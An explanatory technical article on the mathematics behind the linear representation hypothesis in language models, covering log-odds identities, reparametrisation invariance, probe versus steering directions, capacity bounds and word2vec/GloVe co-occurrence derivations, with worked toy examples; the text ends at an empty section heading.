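# Why next-token prediction may produce linear concept representations: the derivations and their limits

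## Next-token prediction, binary concepts and the question of linearity

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network represents the text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Since at least 2013, researchers have found that some properties of text correspond to directions among these vectors. A vector's position along one direction may indicate whether a passage is in English or French, and its position along another may indicate whether the person in it is male or female. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models store concepts in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

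Much practical work relies on the hypothesis. Researchers fit linear classifiers to detect a concept in a model's vectors, and they add vectors to a model's internal state to change what it writes. Why the hypothesis should hold is less obvious. Models are trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that task explicitly requires them to represent gender or language along a line. Several papers try to derive this linearity from the mathematics of next-token prediction, and they start from the same short formula.

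### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, has about 32,000 of them. Write x for the context, meaning the text so far, and y for a candidate next token. From x the model computes a vector f(x), the context embedding, at its final layer. For each token y it also stores a vector g(y) of the same length, the unembedding. The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, which gives every token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

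p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′.

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Actual models fit this template closely. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes the last steps in Pythia-1B, a small open model. A normalisation centres and rescales the final hidden vector, the unembedding matrix maps the result to logits, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation used here, f(x) is the normalised vector, and the g(y) are the 50,304 rows of the unembedding matrix.

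Developers fit f and g to a large body of text by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p(y|x) over all positions in the text, where y is the token that came next. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the same objective as maximising the log-likelihood of the text. The vectors affect the loss only through the probabilities.

Now compare two tokens, y1 and y0, in the same context. Both probabilities have the same denominator Z(x), so it cancels from their ratio:

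p(y1|x) / p(y0|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y1)) / exp(f(x)·g(y0)) = exp(f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0))).

Taking logarithms gives

ln [p(y1|x) / p(y0|x)] = f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0)).

The left side is the log-odds of y1 against y0. It is zero when the two tokens are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The right side is a linear function of f(x) whose coefficients are the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings. The identity is exact and holds for untrained and well-trained models alike.

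An invented model with two-dimensional vectors and a four-word vocabulary illustrates the arithmetic. Its two contexts are "He ruled for forty years and was a good", with f = (1, −1), and "She ruled for forty years and was a good", with f = (1, 1).

| Token | g | Probability after "He ruled…" | Probability after "She ruled…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 0) | 0.831 | 0.117 |
| queen | (2, 2) | 0.112 | 0.862 |
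| man | (−1, 0) | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| woman | (−1, 1) | 0.015 | 0.016 |

After "He ruled…" the four scores are 2, 0, −1 and −2, and the normaliser is 8.89. After "She ruled…" the normaliser is 63.36. Neither normaliser is needed to compare "queen" with "king". The unembedding of "queen" minus that of "king" is (0, 2). Its dot product with the context embedding is −2 in the "He" context, which makes the odds 7.4 to 1 against "queen", and +2 in the "She" context, which makes them 7.4 to 1 in its favour. The loss differs by the same amount: if the "He" sentence continues with "king", the loss at that position is 0.19, and if it continues with "queen", the loss is 2.19.

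### The same predictions from different vectors

The probabilities do not determine the vectors. Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear map that one can undo, such as a rotation, a stretch or a shear, and let b be any fixed vector. Replace every g(y) by Ag(y) + b and every f(x) by A⁻ᵀf(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The new score of a token is

(A⁻ᵀf(x))·(Ag(y) + b) = f(x)·g(y) + (A⁻ᵀf(x))·b.

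In the first term, A cancels, leaving the original score. The second term is the same for every token, so it contributes the same factor to the softmax numerator and to every summand of Z(x), and that factor cancels. The predictions and the loss are therefore unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use this to argue that training does not determine a particular inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths.

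To see the effect in the toy model, let A be the shear that sends (u, v) to (u + v, v), and let b = 0. The inverse transpose of A sends (u, v) to (u, v − u). The unembeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" become (2, 0), (4, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the context embeddings become (1, −2) and (1, 0). The score of "queen" in the "He" context is 4·1 + 2·(−2) = 0, as before, and the other seven scores are also unchanged.

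The shear changes the angles. In the original model, the step from "man" to "king" is (3, 0) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 2). These steps are at a right angle, with a cosine of 0, which might suggest that the model represents royalty and gender separately. After the shear, the same two steps are (3, 0) and (2, 2), with a cosine of 0.71 and an angle of 45 degrees. The cosine between the two context embeddings rises from 0 to 0.45. Steps that were parallel across the two spaces also stop being parallel. The step from the "He" context to the "She" context and the step from "king" to "queen" were both (0, 2). After the shear, the context step is still (0, 2), but the token step is (2, 2).

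The step from "man" to "woman" was (0, 1) and is now (1, 1), but it is still parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", and this holds for every choice of A and b. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies commonly reported quantities by the transformations that preserve them. Maps of the form Ag + b preserve collinearity and the dimension of subspaces, but only a narrower class of maps preserves cosines, distances and norms. A claim that two differences are parallel therefore requires fewer assumptions than a claim that two concepts are orthogonal, which has no meaning until someone chooses an inner product.

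Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this replacement in trained networks. The networks were small image classifiers, but like language models, they end with a linear map from a hidden vector to scores. Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by its inverse. On a dataset of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. On a set of colour photographs, the average cosine change was 0.05, and a similar number of neighbours were replaced. The size of these changes depends on the matrix, and a pure rotation would have produced none.

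The problem also arises outside neural networks. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) derives it for matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems, where the cosines can be arbitrary even though the dot products are unique. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the cosine, and points out that the rescaling disappears if training constrains all vectors to length one. The softmax formula above does not impose this constraint.

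The argument assumes, as Marconato and colleagues do explicitly, that f and g are free functions, but a given architecture may not be able to produce every transformed version of f. In Pythia-1B, the normalisation before the unembedding multiplies each coordinate by its own stored weight, and changing those weights cannot reproduce the effect of a matrix that mixes coordinates. So although the loss alone cannot favour one geometry over another, the architecture or the path that training takes still might.

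### Counterfactual pairs and parallel differences

Finding out whether a model has a direction for gender requires examples that differ only in gender. Park and colleagues treat a concept as a factor that can change while everything else stays fixed, and they consider only concepts with two values, such as male/female or English/French. Two tokens that differ only in one such concept form a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen" for male/female or "king" and "roi" for English/French. Subtracting one token's vector from the other's gives the pair's difference vector.

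Token pairs are fairly easy to collect. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) took the tokens that a model generates after phrases such as "I don't want to" and used another language model to find each verb's base form and supply its past tense, other inflections and French equivalent. This produced more than 300 pairs. Context pairs are harder to collect. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," come close to differing only in gender, but Park and colleagues report that prompts which change one concept and no others are difficult to find.

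Suppose now that the king/queen and man/woman differences are parallel, so that

g("queen") − g("king") = α (g("woman") − g("man"))

for some positive number α. In the toy model α is 2. Taking the dot product of both sides with f(x) and applying the log-odds identity gives a statement about predictions: in every context whatsoever, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are α times the log-odds of "woman" against "man". One direction then serves for both pairs. Anyone who knows how far f(x) lies along it knows which way the model leans on gender, whichever pair of words is at issue.

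Taken literally, this condition is demanding. Consider the context "The beekeeper saw that the hive had lost its". A good model might assign log-odds of 6 to "queen" over "king", or about 400 to 1. With α at 2, it would also have to make "woman" about 20 times as likely as "man" to come next, and nothing about beekeeping supports that. Words have several senses, and counterfactual pairs rarely fit the definition exactly. Park and colleagues therefore expect the differences to align only approximately, and they test whether the differences for counterfactual pairs align more closely than those for random word pairs.

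Researchers have reported approximate alignment of this kind in many settings. Lee and colleagues list reports of linear structure for gender, translation, verb forms and country–capital pairs in the final layer of LLaMA-2, for sentiment in film reviews, for the latitude and longitude of places, and for the board state in a network trained on moves from the game Othello. The evidence is mixed, however. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of the problems on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. Days of the week appear to lie on a circle, and for some relations, such as the one between companies and their chief executives, researchers looked for a linear form and did not find one. Lee and colleagues also note that the softmax formula concerns only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They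 list the reason for this as an open problem.

### What needs explaining

The log-odds identity contains a linear function, but it gives a separate direction for each pair of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 has about half a billion pairs, and the formula does not require the direction for "king" and "queen" to match the direction for "man" and "woman". In the toy model, moving g("woman") from (−1, 1) to (0, 0) makes the man/woman difference (1, 0), at a right angle to the king/queen difference. The identity still holds for every pair, but the model now makes "woman" 2.7 times as likely as "man" after both "He ruled…" and "She ruled…". The identity therefore leaves open why training should lead to models in which a whole family of pairs shares one direction.

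Marconato and colleagues call the ubiquity of linear structure puzzling for a related reason: models with different internal vectors can make identical predictions. The invertible maps described above preserve parallelism, but models with the same predictions can differ in other ways when their vectors don't span the whole space.

Linear concept representations may come from the statistics of text, the loss or the optimiser. English sentences that favour "queen" over "king" mostly favour "woman" over "man" too, and a model that reproduces those probability ratios accurately has less freedom in placing its vectors. The loss may contribute, because it determines which ratios the model must match and how strongly it must suppress continuations that never occur. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps, may settle on a solution in which the differences between vectors are parallel,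 even where the data would allow others. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that linearity can arise in two ways, through matching log-odds and through gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions. They consider the choice of network architecture inessential to both.

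## Formal statements of the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have used the word "linear" for several properties, so an explanation of why training produces linear representations has to specify which one it explains. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses. In the subspace sense, the difference vectors of a concept's counterfactual pairs all point in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe on the model's vector gives the concept's log-odds. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable steering vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

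The three senses are not obviously equivalent. A probe might succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept, and adding the probe's coefficients to the model's vector could then change something other than the concept. Park and colleagues start from the subspace sense, which they define separately for tokens and contexts. They prove that the token version yields a probe and the context version yields a steering vector.

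### One direction for all token pairs

The cone of a vector u, written Cone(u), is the set of all vectors αu with α > 0. It is a ray from the origin. Let Y(0) and Y(1) be the two tokens of a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen", where the first expresses the value 0 of the concept and the second the value 1. A vector u is an unembedding representation of the concept if, for every such pair,

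g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0)) ∈ Cone(u).

The definition uses a ray because the order of the words in each pair matters. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "woman" to "man" could lie on the same line, but they should point in opposite directions. A model with the genders swapped in one pair would still satisfy a definition that used lines. The length of u is arbitrary, since u and 3u define the same ray.

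The measurement theorem concerns the choice between the two tokens of a pair. If u is an unembedding representation, then in every context x

ln [p(Y(1)|x) / p(Y(0)|x)] = α f(x)·u,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair but not on the context. This follows from the log-odds identity, because the definition makes g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0)) equal to αu.

A probe fitted to labelled text may not recover u. For example, if the French text in the sample were mostly about men, the coefficients of an English/French probe could partly reflect maleness. The unembedding representation leaves out such correlations because it depends only on pairs that differ in the target concept, so Park and colleagues suggest viewing it as an ideal probe.

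Some concepts may fail to meet the definition even approximately. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found a common direction, up to noise, for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

### Parallel differences as a claim about probabilities

The measurement theorem leads from vectors to probabilities. A lemma by Marconato and colleagues leads in both directions. Take any four tokens y0, y1, y2 and y3. Apart from components that no context can detect, the difference vectors g(y1) − g(y0) and g(y3) − g(y2) are parallel exactly when a single number β ≠ 0 satisfies

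ln [p(y1|x) / p(y0|x)] = β ln [p(y3|x) / p(y2|x)]

in every context x.

The toy model from the previous section shows how to use this. Add a third context, "At the bus stop stood a", with f = (−1, 0.5). The log-odds are then:

| Context | queen against king | woman against man | king against man | queen against woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He ruled…" | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| "She ruled…" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
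| "At the bus stop…" | 1 | 0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

We can compute this table from the model's output probabilities alone. In every row, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are twice those of "woman" against "man". This ratio must be constant if the two gender differences are parallel. For royalty, the ratio of the log-odds of "king" against "man" to those of "queen" against "woman" varies from row to row. It is 1.5 in the first, 0.75 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The gender differences, (0, 2) and (0, 1), are parallel, but the royalty differences, (3, 0) and (3, 1), are not. By the definition above, this model therefore has a direction for gender but none for royalty.

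To prove the lemma, write δ for g(y1) − g(y0) and δ′ for g(y3) − g(y2). By the log-odds identity, the condition on probabilities is

f(x)·δ = β f(x)·δ′ for every x,

which is the same as

f(x)·(δ − βδ′) = 0 for every x.

So the log-odds are proportional exactly when δ − βδ′ is perpendicular to every context embedding. If the embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so δ = βδ′ and the differences are parallel in the ordinary sense. If they do not, δ − βδ′ can be non-zero without affecting predictions. Marconato and colleagues therefore state the lemma for a subspace N, which contains the combinations of unembedding differences that are perpendicular to every combination with no effect on predictions. δ and βδ′ have the same projection onto N exactly when δ − βδ′ has no effect on predictions.

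The restriction to N can matter greatly in practice. If the toy model had a third coordinate that was 0 for every context, 5 for "queen", −4 for "woman" and 0 for "king" and "man", no probability would change. But the gender differences would become (0, 2, 5) and (0, 1, −4), with a cosine of −0.81, and a researcher who measured that cosine would conclude that the two pairs point in nearly opposite directions. The differences would still be parallel in N, which here consists of the first two coordinates.

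Both sides of the condition are linear in f(x), so checking contexts whose embeddings span the space is enough to establish that it holds in every context. The embeddings in the smaller LLaMA-2 model have 4,096 coordinates, so at most 4,096 well-chosen contexts are needed to check any two pairs. The lemma also allows β to be negative, so it concerns lines, whereas Park and colleagues' definition requires a positive factor.

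The lemma does not refer to meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between four random strings of characters could be parallel too, if their probabilities had the right symmetry. For meaningful words, they expect the symmetry to reflect regularities in the text people write. The lemma thus turns part of the question about geometry into a question about prediction, namely why the log-odds of many different word pairs should rise and fall together, in fixed proportion, across all contexts.

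### One direction for all context pairs

Contexts need a different definition, because a context usually makes one value of a concept more likely without determining it. Park and colleagues' definition must also exclude changes in other concepts, which it does using causal separability. Male/female and English/French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English/French and English/Russian are not, since no choice of word makes a text both French and Russian.

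Let W be the target concept. A vector v is an embedding representation of W if f(x1) − f(x0) ∈ Cone(v) for every pair of contexts that meets two conditions:

p(W = 1|x1) > p(W = 1|x0), and

p(Z|W, x1) = p(Z|W, x0) for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

The first condition makes the step from x0 to x1 relevant to W. The second keeps the step from changing anything else: among continuations with the same value of W, the probabilities of Z stay as they were. (Park and colleagues write the second condition as an equality of probability ratios, which comes to the same thing.)

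The direction v for contexts and the direction u for tokens are linked. If u is the unembedding representation of W and u′ is that of a causally separable concept Z, then

v·u > 0 and v·u′ = 0.

To see why, take two contexts x0 and x1 that meet the conditions. W = 1 is more likely in x1, so the log-odds for a pair that differs in W are higher there, and by the measurement theorem (f(x1) − f(x0))·u is positive. The step from x0 to x1 does not affect Z, so the log-odds for a pair that differs only in Z stay the same, and (f(x1) − f(x0))·u′ is zero. Since f(x1) − f(x0) is a positive multiple of v, v·u is also positive and v·u′ is also zero. Conversely, suppose that W is causally separable from d − 1 other concepts, where d is the number of dimensions, and that their directions together with u form a basis of the space. Then v must lie on the single line perpendicular to those d − 1 directions,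 and v·u > 0 fixes its sign, so the token directions determine v up to length.

The intervention theorem follows quickly. Add cv to the context embedding, for some number c. For a token pair that differs in W, the log-odds become

α(f(x) + cv)·u = α f(x)·u + αc v·u,

which increases with c. For a pair that differs only in Z, the extra term contains v·u′ and vanishes. Adding v therefore changes gender, say, and leaves language as it was.

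The theorem covers only the relative odds within a pair, so it does not guarantee that "queen" becomes the most likely word overall. When Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 along the male/female direction after the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest steering made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely.

The directions u and v are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers and they coincide in some coordinates. If we move "woman" in the toy model to (−1, 2), the gender differences are both (0, 2) and the royalty differences are both (3, 0). Both concepts then have exact directions, and for gender u and v both point along (0, 1). The shear from the previous section, which changes no predictions, turns the gender differences into (2, 2) and leaves the royalty differences at (3, 0). The probe direction for gender becomes u = (1,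 1), but the steering direction has to be perpendicular to (3, 0), so it is still v = (0, 1).

Suppose someone wants to steer the "He ruled…" context, whose embedding after the shear is (1, −2). Adding (0, 2) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from −2 to 2 and leaves those of "king" against "man" at 3. Adding the probe direction (1, 1) has the same effect on gender, but it also raises the log-odds of "king" against "man" from 3 to 6, which takes the odds of a royal word from 20 to 1 to about 400 to 1. A vector that works perfectly as a probe for gender can therefore be a poor choice for changing it. Park and colleagues use a causal inner product to convert one kind of direction into the other.

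### The same direction for every setting of the other concepts

Jiang and colleagues adapt these definitions to a simplified model of text, the latent conditional model. In it, each token corresponds to a complete list of values for m binary concepts, while a context fixes some of the values and leaves the rest unknown. Concept i has a linearly encoded representation in the unembedding space if there is a unit vector u such that, for every list c,

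g(c with concept i set to 1) − g(c with concept i set to 0) ∈ Cone(u).

The definition for contexts has the same form, with f in place of g and a unit vector v in place of u. If u = v, the concept has a matched representation. The shear from the previous section can undo such a match without changing any prediction, so the loss alone does not guarantee a match.

With three concepts, say gender, royalty and language, the token condition for gender covers four pairs: man/woman, king/queen, homme/femme and roi/reine. The context condition covers nine, because each of the other two concepts can be 0, 1 or unknown. With ten concepts, the token condition covers 512 pairs and the context condition 19,683, and the direction must be the same in every pair.

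Jiang and colleagues' model has a token for every combination of concept values. Real vocabularies lack tokens for many combinations. Verbs, for example, have a past tense but no feminine counterpart. Park and colleagues' definition uses only the pairs that exist. Jiang and colleagues also compare a context that fixes a concept at 1 with one that fixes it at 0, whereas Park and colleagues compare any two contexts in which the predicted probability of the concept rises from one to the other and those of the other concepts stay the same. Jiang and colleagues' setting is somewhat less realistic, but its regularity makes it possible to state precisely which differences training should align.

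### Concepts without clean word pairs

The definitions so far rely on counterfactual pairs, and many concepts of practical interest have none. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give truthfulness as an example. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false. Even good pairs are ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in first letter and rank in a deck of cards.

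Nguyen and Leng drop token pairs and define a binary concept as a unit vector in an assumed "canonical" space. To estimate it, they run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as truthful and untruthful ones, and take the difference between the two activations, which are the model's internal vectors at a chosen layer. They scale each difference to length one and treat the results s1, …, sn as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution. This distribution resembles a bell curve for directions, with a density proportional to exp(κ μ·s), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. The log-likelihood of the sample is a constant plus

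κ μ·(s1 + … + sn),

so the best estimate of μ points along the sum of the scaled differences.

The scaling is the main change from the usual method, which averages the raw differences. If one prompt pair gives the difference (10, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the raw average points within 6 degrees of the first, while the scaled sum points halfway between them. Lengths again depend on the choice of coordinates. Nguyen and Leng consider both ordinary length and a length based on the covariance of the unembeddings, which they take from Park and colleagues' causal inner product.

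Their framework covers more concepts, but it assumes linearity, which has to be shown under the other definitions. It defines a concept as a unit vector, so every concept has a direction. The formula also returns a direction for almost any collection of prompts, however scattered their differences. Evidence for linearity therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a high κ or successful probing and steering with the vector.

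### A family of hypotheses

Lee and colleagues ask what could refute the hypothesis. They adopt a distinction between a strong version, that all features a network uses lie along linear directions, and a weak version, that some do. Counterexamples such as circular representations of weekdays already count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because a failure for one feature in one model doesn't rule out linear representations elsewhere. The result can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on Othello games, linear probes separated black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they separated "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

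Yao and colleagues add another item, the set of changes that leave a representation "the same". If an invertible matrix A transforms all of a model's vectors, a displacement v between two vectors becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn every probe into a non-zero displacement in a way that respects all such changes. An inner product supplies a rule, but that rule respects only the changes that preserve the inner product. Probes and displacements also changed differently in the toy model, where the shear moved the gender probe from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and left the steering vector where it was.

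Yao and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects, so evidence for one claim does not automatically support another. They cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) on a "refusal direction", which governs whether a chat model declines a request. Arditi and colleagues added this vector to the model's activations, an operation that depends on the vector's length. They also removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on the line it spans. Both interventions worked, but in Yao and colleagues' view they concern two different objects, which Arditi and colleagues reported as one.

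The architecture also limits which claims make sense. In standard attention, queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so transforming all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged. The angle between two queries therefore depends on the particular parameters and can differ between models with identical behaviour.

Reading and storing a feature also differ in how much room they need. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a set of features linearly represented if the activations at some layer are a weighted sum

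f = z1a1 + … + zmam,

where zi is the value of feature i in the text and ai is its representation vector. The features are linearly accessible if each one has a probe vector bi such that bi·f is within a small error ε of zi. Earlier work often treated the second property as a consequence of the first.

Substituting the sum into the probe gives bi·f = z1 bi·a1 + … + zm bi·am. The probe works if bi·ai is close to 1 and the other products, which measure interference from other features, are close to 0. The representation vectors need not be perpendicular. Garg and colleagues use "cat" and "happy" as an example. If "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the two are 45 degrees apart, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both features exactly.

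When there are more features than dimensions, linear probes need more dimensions than a non-linear decoder does. Suppose that at most k of the m features are active in any one text. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that order k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a non-linear decoder. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions a non-linear decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the number linear probes need. The k² factor arises because interference from up to k features can add up, so each unwanted inner product has to stay below about ε/k. Randomly chosen directions in d dimensions have inner products of order √((log m)/d), and keeping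 these below ε/k requires d to be of order k² log m for a fixed ε.

Park and colleagues' condition v·u′ = 0 is the same requirement with no error allowed, where v corresponds to a representation vector and u′ to another feature's probe. If several concepts are all causally separable from one another and each has both a direction v and a token direction u, their token directions must be linearly independent. This is because if a combination of the token directions adds up to zero, taking its dot product with each concept's v shows that the concept's coefficient is zero. A model with 4,096 dimensions can therefore have at most 4,096 such concepts. If a small error is allowed and the number of active features is held fixed, Garg and colleagues' bound allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

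## Parallel word-vector differences from co-occurrence statistics

The first explanations of parallel differences concerned word vectors, which are simpler than language models. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give each word a fixed vector and fit the vectors to data on which words appear near each other. Researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a result closest to the vector for "queen". Neither method uses analogies in training, so the explanation had to come from the co-occurrence statistics or from how the methods compress them.

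### The table that word2vec compresses

Slide a window of a few words along a corpus and record every pair of a central word a and a neighbour b. Write p(a, b) for the share of pairs that are (a, b), and p(a) and p(b) for the overall shares of the two words. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the pair is

PMI(a, b) = ln [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] = ln [p(b|a) / p(b)].

It is zero if a and b occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.

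The usual form of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns to distinguish real pairs of a central word and its neighbour from random pairs. For every real pair in the corpus, it draws k random neighbours for the same central word. Each word w has two vectors, e(w) for when it is the central word and n(w) for when it is a neighbour. The dot product e(a)·n(b) is the model's log-odds that the pair (a, b) is real.

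Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are optimal. In a corpus of N pairs, (a, b) appears Np(a, b) times as a real pair and, on average, kNp(a)p(b) times as a random one. The best log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of these counts:

e(a)·n(b) = PMI(a, b) − ln k.

Skip-gram therefore factorises a table of PMI values, all shifted by the same constant. The table has a row for every word and a column for every neighbour, and skip-gram replaces it with two sets of much shorter vectors.

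The result assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. With fewer dimensions, the vectors can only approximate the table, and training favours accuracy on frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg measured the gap on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. For k = 1, the training objective was 31% from its optimum with 100 dimensions and 7% with 1,000.

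### From equal ratios to equal differences

Pennington and colleagues, who designed GloVe, suggested that analogies reflect a regularity in ratios of probabilities:

p(b|king) / p(b|queen) = p(b|man) / p(b|woman) for every neighbour b.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) explain in *RAND-WALK* why it is plausible that a word's probability of appearing near "king", divided by its probability of appearing near "queen", roughly equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman". Both ratios should be near 1 for neutral words such as "food", above 1 for "he" or "Henry", and below 1 for "she" or "Elizabeth".

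If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, the condition makes the differences equal. Subtracting the entries for "queen" from those for "king" cancels both p(b) and ln k:

(e(king) − e(queen))·n(b) = ln [p(b|king) / p(b|queen)].

The same holds for "man" and "woman", and the right-hand sides are equal by assumption. If the neighbour vectors span the space, then e(king) − e(queen) equals e(man) − e(woman), as in Marconato and colleagues' lemma with β = 1.

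Here is an invented example with four equally common central words and four neighbours. The entries are p(b|a).

| Neighbour | king | queen | man | woman | king/queen | man/woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| she | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| crown | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| walks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Each neighbour has an overall probability of 0.25, so an entry of 0.4 gives a PMI of ln 1.6 = 0.47 and an entry of 0.1 gives ln 0.4 = −0.92. The PMI values for "king" are (0.47, −0.92, 0.47, −0.92) and those for "queen" are (−0.92, 0.47, 0.47, −0.92). Their difference is (1.39, −1.39, 0, 0), which is also the difference between "man" and "woman".

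Three dimensions are enough to store this table. Let e be (1, 1, 1) for "king", (1, −1, 1) for "queen", (1, 1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1, −1) for "woman". Let n be (−0.22, 0.69, 0) for "he", (−0.22, −0.69, 0) for "she", (−0.22, 0, 0.69) for "crown" and (−0.22, 0, −0.69) for "walks". The dot product of each e with each n then equals the PMI of that pair of words, up to rounding. The second coordinate of e represents gender and the third represents royalty.

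The derivation has two gaps, since it assumes both the ratio condition and an exact factorisation. Arora and colleagues regard the second gap as serious. When they fitted vectors to PMI, the average error per entry was 17%, and the formula for solving an analogy contains six dot products. The best answer usually scores only slightly higher than the runner-up, so errors of this size could easily have led to wrong answers.

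### Text as a random walk

Arora and colleagues address the approximation error with a model of how text is generated. A hidden "discourse vector" c represents the current subject and changes slightly after each word. The probability that word a comes next is proportional to exp(c·v(a)), where v(a) is the word's vector. This is the softmax formula of a language model, with c in place of the context embedding.

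The model makes three assumptions about the geometry:

- Over time, the discourse vector visits all directions equally.
- Each step of the walk is short.
- The word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they have no preferred direction, although their lengths vary.

Isotropy makes the softmax normaliser almost the same for nearly every c, so a constant Z can replace it. Two neighbouring words share almost the same discourse vector, which means that p(a, b) is approximately the average of exp(c·(v(a) + v(b))) over all directions c, divided by Z². In d dimensions, the dot product in the exponent has roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance |v(a) + v(b)|²/d. The average of exp(t) for a normal variable t with mean 0 and variance s² is exp(s²/2), so

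ln p(a, b) ≈ |v(a) + v(b)|² / 2d − 2 ln Z.

The same calculation for one word gives ln p(a) ≈ |v(a)|² / 2d − ln Z. Subtracting the two single-word formulas from the formula for the pair leaves

PMI(a, b) ≈ v(a)·v(b) / d.

This explains why vectors with a few hundred coordinates can approximate a table with tens of thousands of columns, but it doesn't explain the ratio condition. Arora and colleagues still assume that condition, though they allow it to hold only with noise, and they show that the noise largely averages out. The difference v(king) − v(queen) has only d unknown coordinates, but each of the n words in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for it. If the word vectors are close enough to isotropic, solving all the equations together multiplies the relative error by about √(d/n), up to a constant. With 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words in their Wikipedia vocabulary, √(d/n) is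 roughly a fifteenth.

Their measurements support parts of the model. For 1,000 random discourse vectors, the normaliser mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. The model predicts a linear relationship between the squared length of a word's vector and the logarithm of its frequency, and the measured correlation was 0.75. The evidence for shared directions is weaker, because the difference vectors for a relation were only partly aligned. For each relation in an analogy test, they computed the main direction of the difference vectors, and the average cosine between a difference and that direction was 0.51, an angle of about 59 degrees.

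Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) criticise the isotropy assumption in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They point out that perfect isotropy would give the PMI table d identical eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues measured on real text are widely spread. This counts against the strict model more than against the noise argument, which only requires the smallest singular value of the word-vector matrix to be a reasonable fraction of the typical one. Arora and colleagues found a fraction of about one third. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) object to using the same vector for a word as centre and as neighbour, because the PMI table would then have no negative eigenvalues, and tables from typical corpora do have them.

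### Paraphrases and parallelograms

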